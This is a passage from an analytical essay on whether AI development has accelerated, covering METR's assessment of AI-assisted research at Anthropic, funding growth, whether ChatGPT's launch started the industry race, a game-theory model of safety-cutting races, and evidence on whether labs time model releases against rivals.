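The size of the acceleration is less certain than the change of direction. 机器之心 reported that METR put the acceleration at between 4 and 10 times. The steep line covers only nine months, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. Mowshowitz reported a worry that the figures might not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also noted that the researcher Toby Ord feared the curve's shape was a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted it.

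*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI fixed a problem with pretraining. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then apply that research with computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw called this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming it was certainly right, and criticised METR for leaving it out.

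Anthropic's loss figures support gw. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.016 a year. From Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5.2 in November, it fell by about 0.022 a year, or 0.042 with the best internal model in place of Fable 5.2. The decline sped up by a factor of roughly 1.4 or 2.6, far less than OpenAI's sevenfold change. These estimates are rough because each slope connects only two models. But if cheaper chips or a widely known method had caused OpenAI's change, Anthropic's should have been closer to it in size.

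Capability indices did not speed up as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December METR offered a possible explanation, which it called a hypothesis and had reviewed less than its usual reports. It suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that predicts text much better might then gain less on tests that reward long reasoning. In any case, loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

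### How much AI contributes to AI research

METR conducted the most detailed outside study of AI-assisted research, at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

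METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

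METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It was much less certain in guessing that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8 and everything else about 0.2. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

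Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry for a company that wants a slower race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

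The same scores also have other explanations. dprkay redrew METR's chart and thought the data fitted a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. nostalgebraist gives AI assistance an even smaller role, arguing that coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have doubled OpenAI's rate of improvement, so a similar doubling at Anthropic a year later need not have come from them either. METR partly concedes this in its remark about late 2025. The published scores do not refute the argument, though the redacted evidence may.

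The labs' own figures vary with what they measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

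A simple example shows why that condition matters. Suppose research output equals C^(1/3) × R^(2/3), where C is the amount of useful code and R is the rest of a researcher's work. If C grows eightfold and R stays the same, output doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But if the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as many lines provide only four times as much useful code, and output grows by a factor of about 1.6.

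Anthropic's public and private estimates also differed in tone. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reported that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

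Employees tend to estimate larger gains from AI. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as speeding up all of employees' work fourfold, including meetings and planning as well as coding. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

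In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of that increase could come from staff learning which tasks to hand over. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with forecasts based on benchmarks. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecasts gave lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI can still speed up research by doing many short tasks, but benchmark scores are a poor guide to the size of that speedup.

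### Where the money came from

AI companies could not have bought their current computing power with the money they had in 2022. In early 2023, Anthropic sought $1 billion from investors, which was meant to last 18 months. Its share sale in November 2026 raised $81 billion.

Revenue grew along with investment. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Todd described a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which in turn leads to better models.

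Part of the increase in the growth rate is a composition effect like the one in the release counts. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

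Anthropic's securities filing, which Fortune reported in November 2026, shows how this money creates pressure to keep going. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep contributing, and both depend on customers preferring its models to its rivals'.

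### Why competition and resources are hard to separate

ChatGPT's success is a large part of why investors paid for so many chips. It showed that the public wanted chatbots and led Google and others to spend more to keep up. The money in turn allowed new competitors such as xAI to enter. Anyone who says that computing power set the pace regardless of the labs' choices still has to explain why so much of it was available.

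The effects of money and rivalry don't divide into separate shares. Suppose the frontier would improve by 10 points a year with little money and little rivalry, 14 with money alone, 12 with rivalry alone and 20 with both. Removing rivalry would then lower the yearly improvement by 6 points, and removing money would lower it by 8. Those reductions add up to 14, although money and rivalry together added only 10. Each side can therefore credit its favoured cause with most of the increase and be right about what would happen without that cause.

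Companies rushed out many models in 2023, but GPT-4 remained the best for almost a year, and growth on Epoch's index did not accelerate until about 17 months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved through 2025, even though its competition had become much stronger. Rivalry could make companies release what they had, but it could not quickly produce a better base model. This timing is good evidence for technical limits, though it also fits a slower effect of rivalry, since companies need time to raise money, build data centres and train models.

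Training methods also come from particular companies. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and at first only OpenAI's own progress sped up. People who count OpenAI as safety-focused could cite this as another case of such a lab setting the pace. But a little over four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.3 on Epoch's index against 135.2 for o1-preview. Either DeepSeek was already close to the same method, in which case OpenAI sped up the field by only a few months, or it copied OpenAI's method very quickly, in which case the effect could have been much larger.

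Labs rarely publish the date a model finished training, which would help separate the causes of faster releases. Pressure from rivals mostly affects how long a finished model waits for release, while computing power and better methods affect how long it takes to make. The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022 and reached the public that November, so OpenAI had most of a year it could cut from its release cycle without training models any faster.

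Outsiders would also need to know how labs divide their computing power. A company that responds to a rival by moving chips from safety research to its next product has sped up because of competition, even if its total supply is unchanged. METR planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study before METR reached a conclusion.

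The next year of scores should make AI's own contribution clearer. If Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting reinforcement learning late, its rate of improvement should settle at the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance caused it, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve. If gw's account of OpenAI's pretraining is right, the steep fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research.

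The most useful evidence would come from unexpected events that change either a lab's computing power or its competition, but not both. If a faulty power connection makes a data centre open three months late, the lab has less computing power but faces the same competition. A rival's surprise launch increases competition but barely changes the lab's computing power at first, because no lab can buy and install many chips within a few weeks. Comparing release dates after many events of each kind would show whether labs respond more to computing power or to competition.

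## Whether the race would have started without ChatGPT

ChatGPT's surprise launch happened only once, so nobody can compare the months that followed with what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. The launch caused the race if safety-focused labs set the pace, but it only affected when the race started if the pace depended on computing power and training methods. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what other companies had ready in 2022 and guessing what they would have done with it.

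### Chatbots before ChatGPT

At least six systems in 2022 resembled ChatGPT in some way, and outsiders could use five of them.

| System | Date in 2022 | Who could use it | Likely reason it did not start a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models | From March | Programmers and other account holders, mostly for a fee | OpenAI sold them as a tool for developers |
| Meta's BlenderBot 3 | August | People in the US, on a public website | It flopped |
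| Google's LaMDA, in AI Test Kitchen | August in the US, October in Australia and New Zealand | Small groups who signed up | It offered three narrow demonstrations |
| Character.AI | September | Anyone, free, on a website | Users talked to invented characters, mostly for fun |
| DeepMind's Sparrow | September (research paper) | Nobody outside DeepMind's own studies | The public never saw it |
| Meta's Galactica | November | Anyone, on a public website | Meta withdrew it after three days because it made up research |

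Anthropic also had Claude, which it was keeping in-house.

Google's LaMDA was further from release than its age suggests. Chung (2022), in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*, wrote that Google had been testing it internally for a year. It still had difficulty telling harmless messages from hostile ones, so it sometimes failed to answer harmless messages that contained certain terms.

DeepMind's plans for Sparrow were vague. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the lab was considering a "private beta", a trial for invited users, sometime that year. Hassabis wanted to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. In February he told the Swiss newspaper NZZ (English version on the website of CBMM, a research centre at MIT) that Google was still deciding what its chatbot had to be able to do before it went public. In *AI leader says field's new territory is promising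 but risky* (2023), Axios still expected a wider release of Sparrow that year, but DeepMind never opened it to the public, and Google released Bard instead. All these statements came after ChatGPT's launch, so they are poor evidence of what DeepMind had intended before it.

### The argument that a similar product was months away

OpenAI itself was the company most likely to release a similar product. Schulman told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan to launch a few chatbots with GPT-4, the public would have had a better chatbot about three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch date. Microsoft was also planning a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, so Google's search business would probably have faced a challenger at about the same time.

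Pichai told a conference in October 2025 that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He said the chatbot had not yet reached a level people would have accepted from Google, and that releasing it then would have carried a lot of risk.

The necessary knowledge was also spreading. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published in early 2022, showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. Time reported that DeepMind's ethics board discussed whether publishing would help less scrupulous companies. The lab went ahead partly because, in Hassabis's words, "we weren't the only people to know". Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's chatbots, took their knowledge with them when they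 left in 2021 to found Character.AI.

Big companies were becoming bolder, at least with demonstrations. Google opened the waiting list for AI Test Kitchen three months before ChatGPT's launch, and the news article *Google has opened up the waitlist to talk to its experimental AI* (2022) noted that Meta had made "an almost identical move" earlier that month.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin gives a less flattering account than Pichai. Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University, said that Google had "messed up" by underinvesting after it published the transformer in 2017, and that it was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Brin had no daily role at Google in 2022, so Pichai knew more about its plans. But Pichai was responsible for the delay, so he has more reason to describe it as short.

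Google's behaviour fits Brin's account better. It kept Meena and LaMDA from general use for 34 months, but opened Bard only 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. A lack of technology can't explain most of that difference. Even Pichai said ChatGPT excited him because "the window had shifted", which suggests that another company's launch had made Google's own easier. If so, "a few months" is probably too short an estimate for a world where nobody else went first.

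Anthropic was probably not about to release anything either. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, reports that Mallaby found OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. This shows that people at OpenAI believed the rumour, but a false rumour is weak evidence that rivals were about to launch.

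### The argument that no other chatbot would have had the same effect

OpenAI's staff did not think they had made a breakthrough. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023) that they had not wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". John Schulman recalled that the friends and relatives who tried it liked it but that "no one really raved about it". According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he has also said that, with hindsight, a few people could have built a GPT-3.5-level model in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, the technology could have gone unused for years.

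Schulman attributes ChatGPT's success to its being easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. Account holders could already type requests to GPT-3.5 models on OpenAI's website, but they had to choose among models and settings and pay after a free trial. ChatGPT was a free page with a box to type in, and its replies took account of earlier messages in the conversation. Mark Beccue, an industry analyst quoted by TechTarget, said language models "would not have taken off if it wasn't for that interface".

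ChatGPT was also useful for more things than its rivals. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of a podcast interview with Schulman, describes Meena and LaMDA as chatbots with personas, which people used for fun rather than for practical work such as reorganising code. The same was true of Character.AI, where people could talk to imitations of celebrities. Such chatbots gave people little reason to stop using Google's search engine.

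ChatGPT's good behaviour also mattered, though this advantage is easy to exaggerate. It made things up, as Galactica did, but OpenAI had trained it to refuse many harmful requests. It was less restrictive than DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safeguards some of the company's executives had found heavy-handed, according to the Roose column reproduced by Tony. ChatGPT would discuss politics, sex and religion. It might have bored people if it had refused much more, or been withdrawn like Galactica if it had refused much less.

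All of these explanations came after ChatGPT had succeeded. Futurism's *Like, honestly, we don't understand. We don't know* quotes Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, as saying of the chatbot's popularity, "we don't understand". If the people who built ChatGPT could not say why it succeeded, nobody can be sure that a slightly different chatbot would have failed.

Free and open access probably did the most to change executives' minds. Google's managers already knew from LaMDA what a chatbot could do. They did not know how many people wanted one, and they could not find out from AI Test Kitchen because Google admitted only small groups to it. A million people signed up for ChatGPT in five days, which showed a level of demand that no private test could have revealed.

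The length of the wait for another such success depends on how likely each developer was to have one. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance in any month of launching a chatbot that catches on. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

so the average wait is about three months. If each developer's chance is only 1%, the monthly figure falls to just under 4% and the average wait rises to a little over two years. Merely counting the chatbots that were nearly ready therefore cannot settle the matter. In 2022 the public could try several, and until ChatGPT none set off a race.

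The calculation also wrongly treats the developers' decisions as independent. Anthropic was reluctant to start a race, and Google feared for its reputation. If each company was waiting for another to go first, the wait could have been much longer than the formula gives. Once one company moved, the others would follow quickly, as they did after ChatGPT's launch.

### Months, years or a different kind of race

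People who say ChatGPT started the race may mean that it brought the race forward by months or by years, or that it changed what kind of race it was.

The evidence best suggests that without ChatGPT the race would have started only months later, because OpenAI already had a better model and planned to release it. The main doubt is whether the planned chatbots would have been free. OpenAI had at first restricted access to GPT-3, and it did the same with GPT-4. A restricted GPT-4 would have impressed experts but might not have shown Google how many ordinary people wanted a chatbot. The delay could then have been longer than three and a half months, though Microsoft's plans for Bing make a delay of several years unlikely.

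A delay of years would be more plausible if OpenAI had never existed. Google might have kept holding back its chatbots. Another *Book Review* of Mallaby's history, on the blog Millicosm, argues that language models had never been as central to Google's strategy as they were to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would also have lacked the model behind the new Bing, and Anthropic's founders might never have worked together. But these points concern seven years of OpenAI's work, including GPT-3, and are weak evidence about the effect of one launch in November 2022. Critics who blame the launch for years of acceleration often combine its effects with those of OpenAI's other work.

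Mallaby argues that ChatGPT changed the character of the race. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releases, he writes, but after consumers took to ChatGPT "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months after the launch, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Pichai demanded that DeepMind turn to building its own large language model, which became Gemini. Hassabis has since said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more scientific work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Stanford GSB (2026) reported that in June 2026 he was still describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history.

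DeepMind and OpenAI had competed since 2015, but mostly through research, and few people outside the field noticed who was ahead. After ChatGPT they competed for the public's attention, with their parent companies' or investors' money at stake. This change is well documented, but it is harder to show that it depended on ChatGPT in particular. Mallaby links it to consumers' enthusiasm, and a popular chatbot based on GPT-4 would presumably have excited consumers too.

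Without ChatGPT, people might have expected more of chatbots, and this difference might have lasted. The first chatbot most people used was hastily prepared and built on an old model, and other companies learned from its success that the public would forgive many mistakes. If people had first used GPT-4, released after months of testing, Google might have found it harder to release Bard as an "experiment". The public would also have had less time to get used to weaker models before stronger ones arrived.

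Mallaby leans toward thinking that some race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and rejects the idea that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition within the US. The reviewer argues that nuclear treaties show more hostile countries have managed to cooperate, and that Mallaby's own account suggests Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons unrelated to China. This is a fair objection to the claim that a race was inevitable, but it doesn't show that one was still avoidable by late 2022, when OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.

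### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful records are plans that companies wrote before 30 November 2022, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit what happened next. Google's plans would show whether it had set a date for releasing a chatbot open to the public. If it had planned one for the first half of 2023, Pichai's "few months" would be right. If it had planned only another version of AI Test Kitchen, Brin's explanation would be more plausible, and more of Google's entry could be attributed to the launch.

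OpenAI's plan for GPT-4 would show whether the company meant to make the accompanying chatbots free and open to everyone. Microsoft's schedule for Bing would show how much of its February launch was fixed before ChatGPT came out. Musk's lawsuit has made one of Altman's emails from October 2022 public, so more of OpenAI's records may emerge the same way.

Budgets would help measure ChatGPT's effect on later years. Roose reported that OpenAI had reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft by early February 2023. If the two companies had agreed on roughly that sum before ChatGPT's launch, ChatGPT's success cannot explain the investment. For Google and Meta, researchers could compare the amounts approved by October 2022 for AI chip orders in 2023 with the amounts the companies actually spent. A small difference would suggest that they would have spent the money anyway, while a large one would support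 the claim that ChatGPT sped up the field by more than the few months between its launch and GPT-4's.

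## Whether labs release models in answer to one another

Ten major labs released 215 models between January 2023 and July 2026, by Mehmet Baykar's count. These releases offer many more chances than ChatGPT's launch alone to see whether one lab's release affects another's. A release might change when a rival releases its model, what that model can do and what it costs, or only how the rival announces it. Game theory suggests why labs might hurry.

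### Why racing teams give up safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Four quantities describe the race:

- capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI, and chance sets it anywhere between 0 and μ;
- safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and each team chooses its own;
- μ is the highest possible capability, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners;
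- enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety (s = 1), each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety to 0.99 raises its chance to about 51%. The extra percentage point is worth about 0.01 to that team, while the added risk of disaster reduces its expected payoff by only about 0.005, because the risk matters only if the team wins. So it lowers its safety, and its rival does the same for the same reason. They stop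 at s = 0.5, where a further cut would lose as much as it gained. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team still has a 50% chance of winning.

In general, teams without information choose s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. In this example, having five teams instead of two would raise the risk to 80%, and halving the enmity between two teams would remove the risk.

If the two teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The leading team then sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Frontier labs are closer to this case because they can test each other's public models, though not the unreleased ones.

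Armstrong and colleagues' model has no release dates. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and the race has one winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams and that the race could unfold gradually.

Later models fill some of these gaps. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds, in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly than careless ones, but only the careless developer bears the risk. In ordinary investment theory, a company facing a large and irreversible mistake does better to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second can cancel out this reason to wait, so that competitors deploy early however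 large the shared catastrophe would be.

These theoretical models fit a race for a lasting advantage better than they fit the release of GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6, because a typical lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks and a lab that falls behind can try again with its next version. Labs have a reason to hurry in theory, but showing that they did requires evidence from actual releases.

### Why close release dates prove little

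Releases often come within days of each other, which looks like a reaction. But they would do so by chance too. If releases arrive at random at an average rate of r a day, the chance of at least one in t days is 1 − exp(−rt). Baykar listed 84 releases in 2025, so the chance for any given week was

1 − exp(−84 × 7/365) ≈ 0.80.

If a lab picked its launch date at random, there would be an 80% chance of another model coming out in the following week. If only rival flagships are counted, at 15 a year, the chance is still about 25%.

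Shared launch dates are rarer. 凤凰网 counted eight Anthropic and six OpenAI flagship releases in the first 265 days of 2026. If the dates were random, the two companies would share 8 × 6/265, or 0.18, launch dates on average. They shared at least two, one in February and one on 22 September. The probability of two or more by chance is about 1.5%, or about 3% if neither company launches at weekends. This hints at something other than chance, but people noticed the shared dates before anyone calculated the odds, which makes such coincidences look more surprising than they are. One of the February releases was a specialised programming model, which might not count as a flagship under a strict definition.

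The same article reported that ten Chinese companies had released at least 28 flagships in those 265 days, with four companies launching between 20 and 24 April. The 265 days divide into 53 five-day periods, and the chance that at least one of them would have four or more releases is about 11%. For a single period chosen in advance, the chance is 0.2%.

Labs can also release models close together because they plan around the same dates, not because they are responding to one another. Four Chinese companies launched models in the week before the Spring Festival, and each had its own reason to finish before the holiday. Conferences and the end of summer can have the same effect.

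A lab that starts building a model after seeing a rival's will need months to release it, as Google did between its code red over ChatGPT and the launch of Gemini. Looking for clusters of releases therefore misses slow responses, and it also picks up coincidences. Evidence about motive is more useful, and the best of it concerns OpenAI at the end of 2025.

### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, six days after OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the following week. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red".

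Sam Altman wrote, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," according to *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users*. He set up daily calls for the people responsible for improving the chatbot and encouraged others to join them temporarily. To make room, OpenAI would postpone advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that he also wanted to pause side projects, including the Sora video generator, for eight weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) noted that he called for a "surge" without saying exactly which fixes should come first.

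"You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," Altman has said, according to Fortune (2025). Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told the magazine that he sees a new competitor as something like a pandemic, to be fought immediately and forcefully. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), however, chief research officer Mark Chen said the company had declared code reds before, to make staff drop less important work and concentrate on one goal.

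OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. 9to5Mac had relayed a report in The Verge that the company was planning to launch on 9 December. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, which drew on the same reporting, says that OpenAI had originally wanted to release the model later in the month but chose an earlier date because of pressure from competitors. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says that some employees reportedly asked for a delay so that the company could improve the model further.

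OpenAI disputed this account. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and businesses including Notion, Shopify and Zoom had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, pointed out that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman sent the memo. Goldman (2025) reported that the memo promised a new reasoning model for the following week. Executives also said it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, because OpenAI develops several releases at the same time (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

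Both accounts could be largely right. GPT-5.2 came out only 23 days after Gemini 3. That is too little time to build and test a frontier model, so Google could have had little influence on GPT-5.2's capabilities, but it is enough time to move the launch of a nearly finished model. Simo had an obvious reason to deny that OpenAI was rushing, while the account of an earlier date comes from unnamed sources. The requests for more time make a hurried launch more believable, although some employees probably want a delay before most launches.

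Even if OpenAI did hurry, the effect on its release interval was modest. GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1. Had OpenAI waited until the last day of December, the second interval would have been 49 days. On these reports, OpenAI was already planning a much shorter interval, and Gemini 3 accounts for at most 20 of the 68 days by which it shrank.

The GPT-5.2 announcement shows a clearer response to rivals. In it, OpenAI compared the model with theirs on GDPval, its own test of professional work, and reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Five days later OpenAI released an image generator, which Fortune described as an attempt to match the excitement over Google's Nano Banana. But the code red also delayed other products, so it did not simply make OpenAI release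 more.

### Other releases that came close together

The other well-known cases have less evidence behind them. The table separates the possible effects on date, content and announcement.

| Release | Rival's release | Date | Content | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Google's conference, 14 May | Perhaps chosen to come first | No sign of a change | Got in ahead of Google's news |
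| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | Probably moved forward, by 20 days at most | Little or no change | Compared the model with Gemini 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Each other, on the same day | Unknown | No time for a change | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Probably unchanged | No time for a change | Claimed to beat Anthropic's best models |
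| Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September 2026 | Each other, on the same day | Unknown | No time to change the models, only their prices | Both stressed lower prices |

OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Companies publish the dates of these events well in advance, so the conference cannot have taken OpenAI by surprise and forced a last-minute change of plans. OpenAI knew when Google would be in the news and could easily have timed its presentation to come first, but the dates alone do not prove that it did so deliberately.

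Competition can also move a release date when no rival is about to launch anything, and a study of clustered releases would miss such a case. Fortune (2024) reported that many OpenAI staff thought the reasoning model o1 was not ready in September 2024, but that Altman pushed to launch it to strengthen the company's reputation as a leader in AI.

The February launches are harder to interpret. *Three Models Dropped on the Same Day. Nobody Blinked* (2026), a blog post, dates GPT-5.3-Codex, Opus 4.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5 to Friday 7 February. But 7 February was a Saturday, and Opus 4.6 came out on Thursday the 5th, so the post is not reliable evidence that GLM-5 launched on the same day as the other two. OpenAI or Anthropic might have heard of the other's plans and moved its own launch by a few hours or days, but the shared date is not enough to tell whether either did, or which.

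Labs released even more models in the first week of September 2026. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report on "model fatigue", lists the releases by day. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday. On Thursday, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and a university in Abu Dhabi published its open K2 Horizon models.

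Meta's model overtook Google's on one widely used index about five hours after Google's was released, according to TMTPost. Meta could not have trained a model in response in that time. OpenAI's Astra was not a sudden reply either. 钛媒体's *AGI，真的来了？* says that OpenAI had been signalling the launch for half a month, and that by 18 August the company had judged that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Anthropic's release may still have influenced how OpenAI presented the model. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

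Altman told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, and that the recent rush was partly due to people coming back from summer holidays. This would explain a busy week even if no lab was reacting to another. But the labs had kept releasing models over the summer. Anthropic had released Opus 5 in late July, Meta had updated Muse Spark about a month before, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash model in six weeks. Holidays also come every year, so they cannot explain why releases are more frequent than in 2023.

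Others interviewed for the same report put more weight on competition. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, said that developers were competing for customers' budgets and wanted to show that they were innovating at least as fast as their rivals. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI start-up Runpod, thought companies felt forced to keep attracting attention. If they are right, labs need only avoid going quiet for too long, which would shorten everyone's release interval without making each launch a response to a particular rival's.

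The releases later that month show how hard it is to tell whether a lab is responding to a rival or following its own schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched cheaper models on 22 September, and *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) described the two companies as racing. Anthropic then released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. But Anthropic had already said that Sonnet 5.5 would arrive within weeks, and OpenAI had a developer conference that week. The prices are better evidence of a reaction, since a company can change a price overnight.

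### Who moves first

Release dates alone don't show which company started an exchange, because a company may release first in response to what it expects a rival to do. OpenAI moved first with ChatGPT, but some of its executives already feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. It also moved first with GPT-4o, possibly because it expected an announcement from Google.

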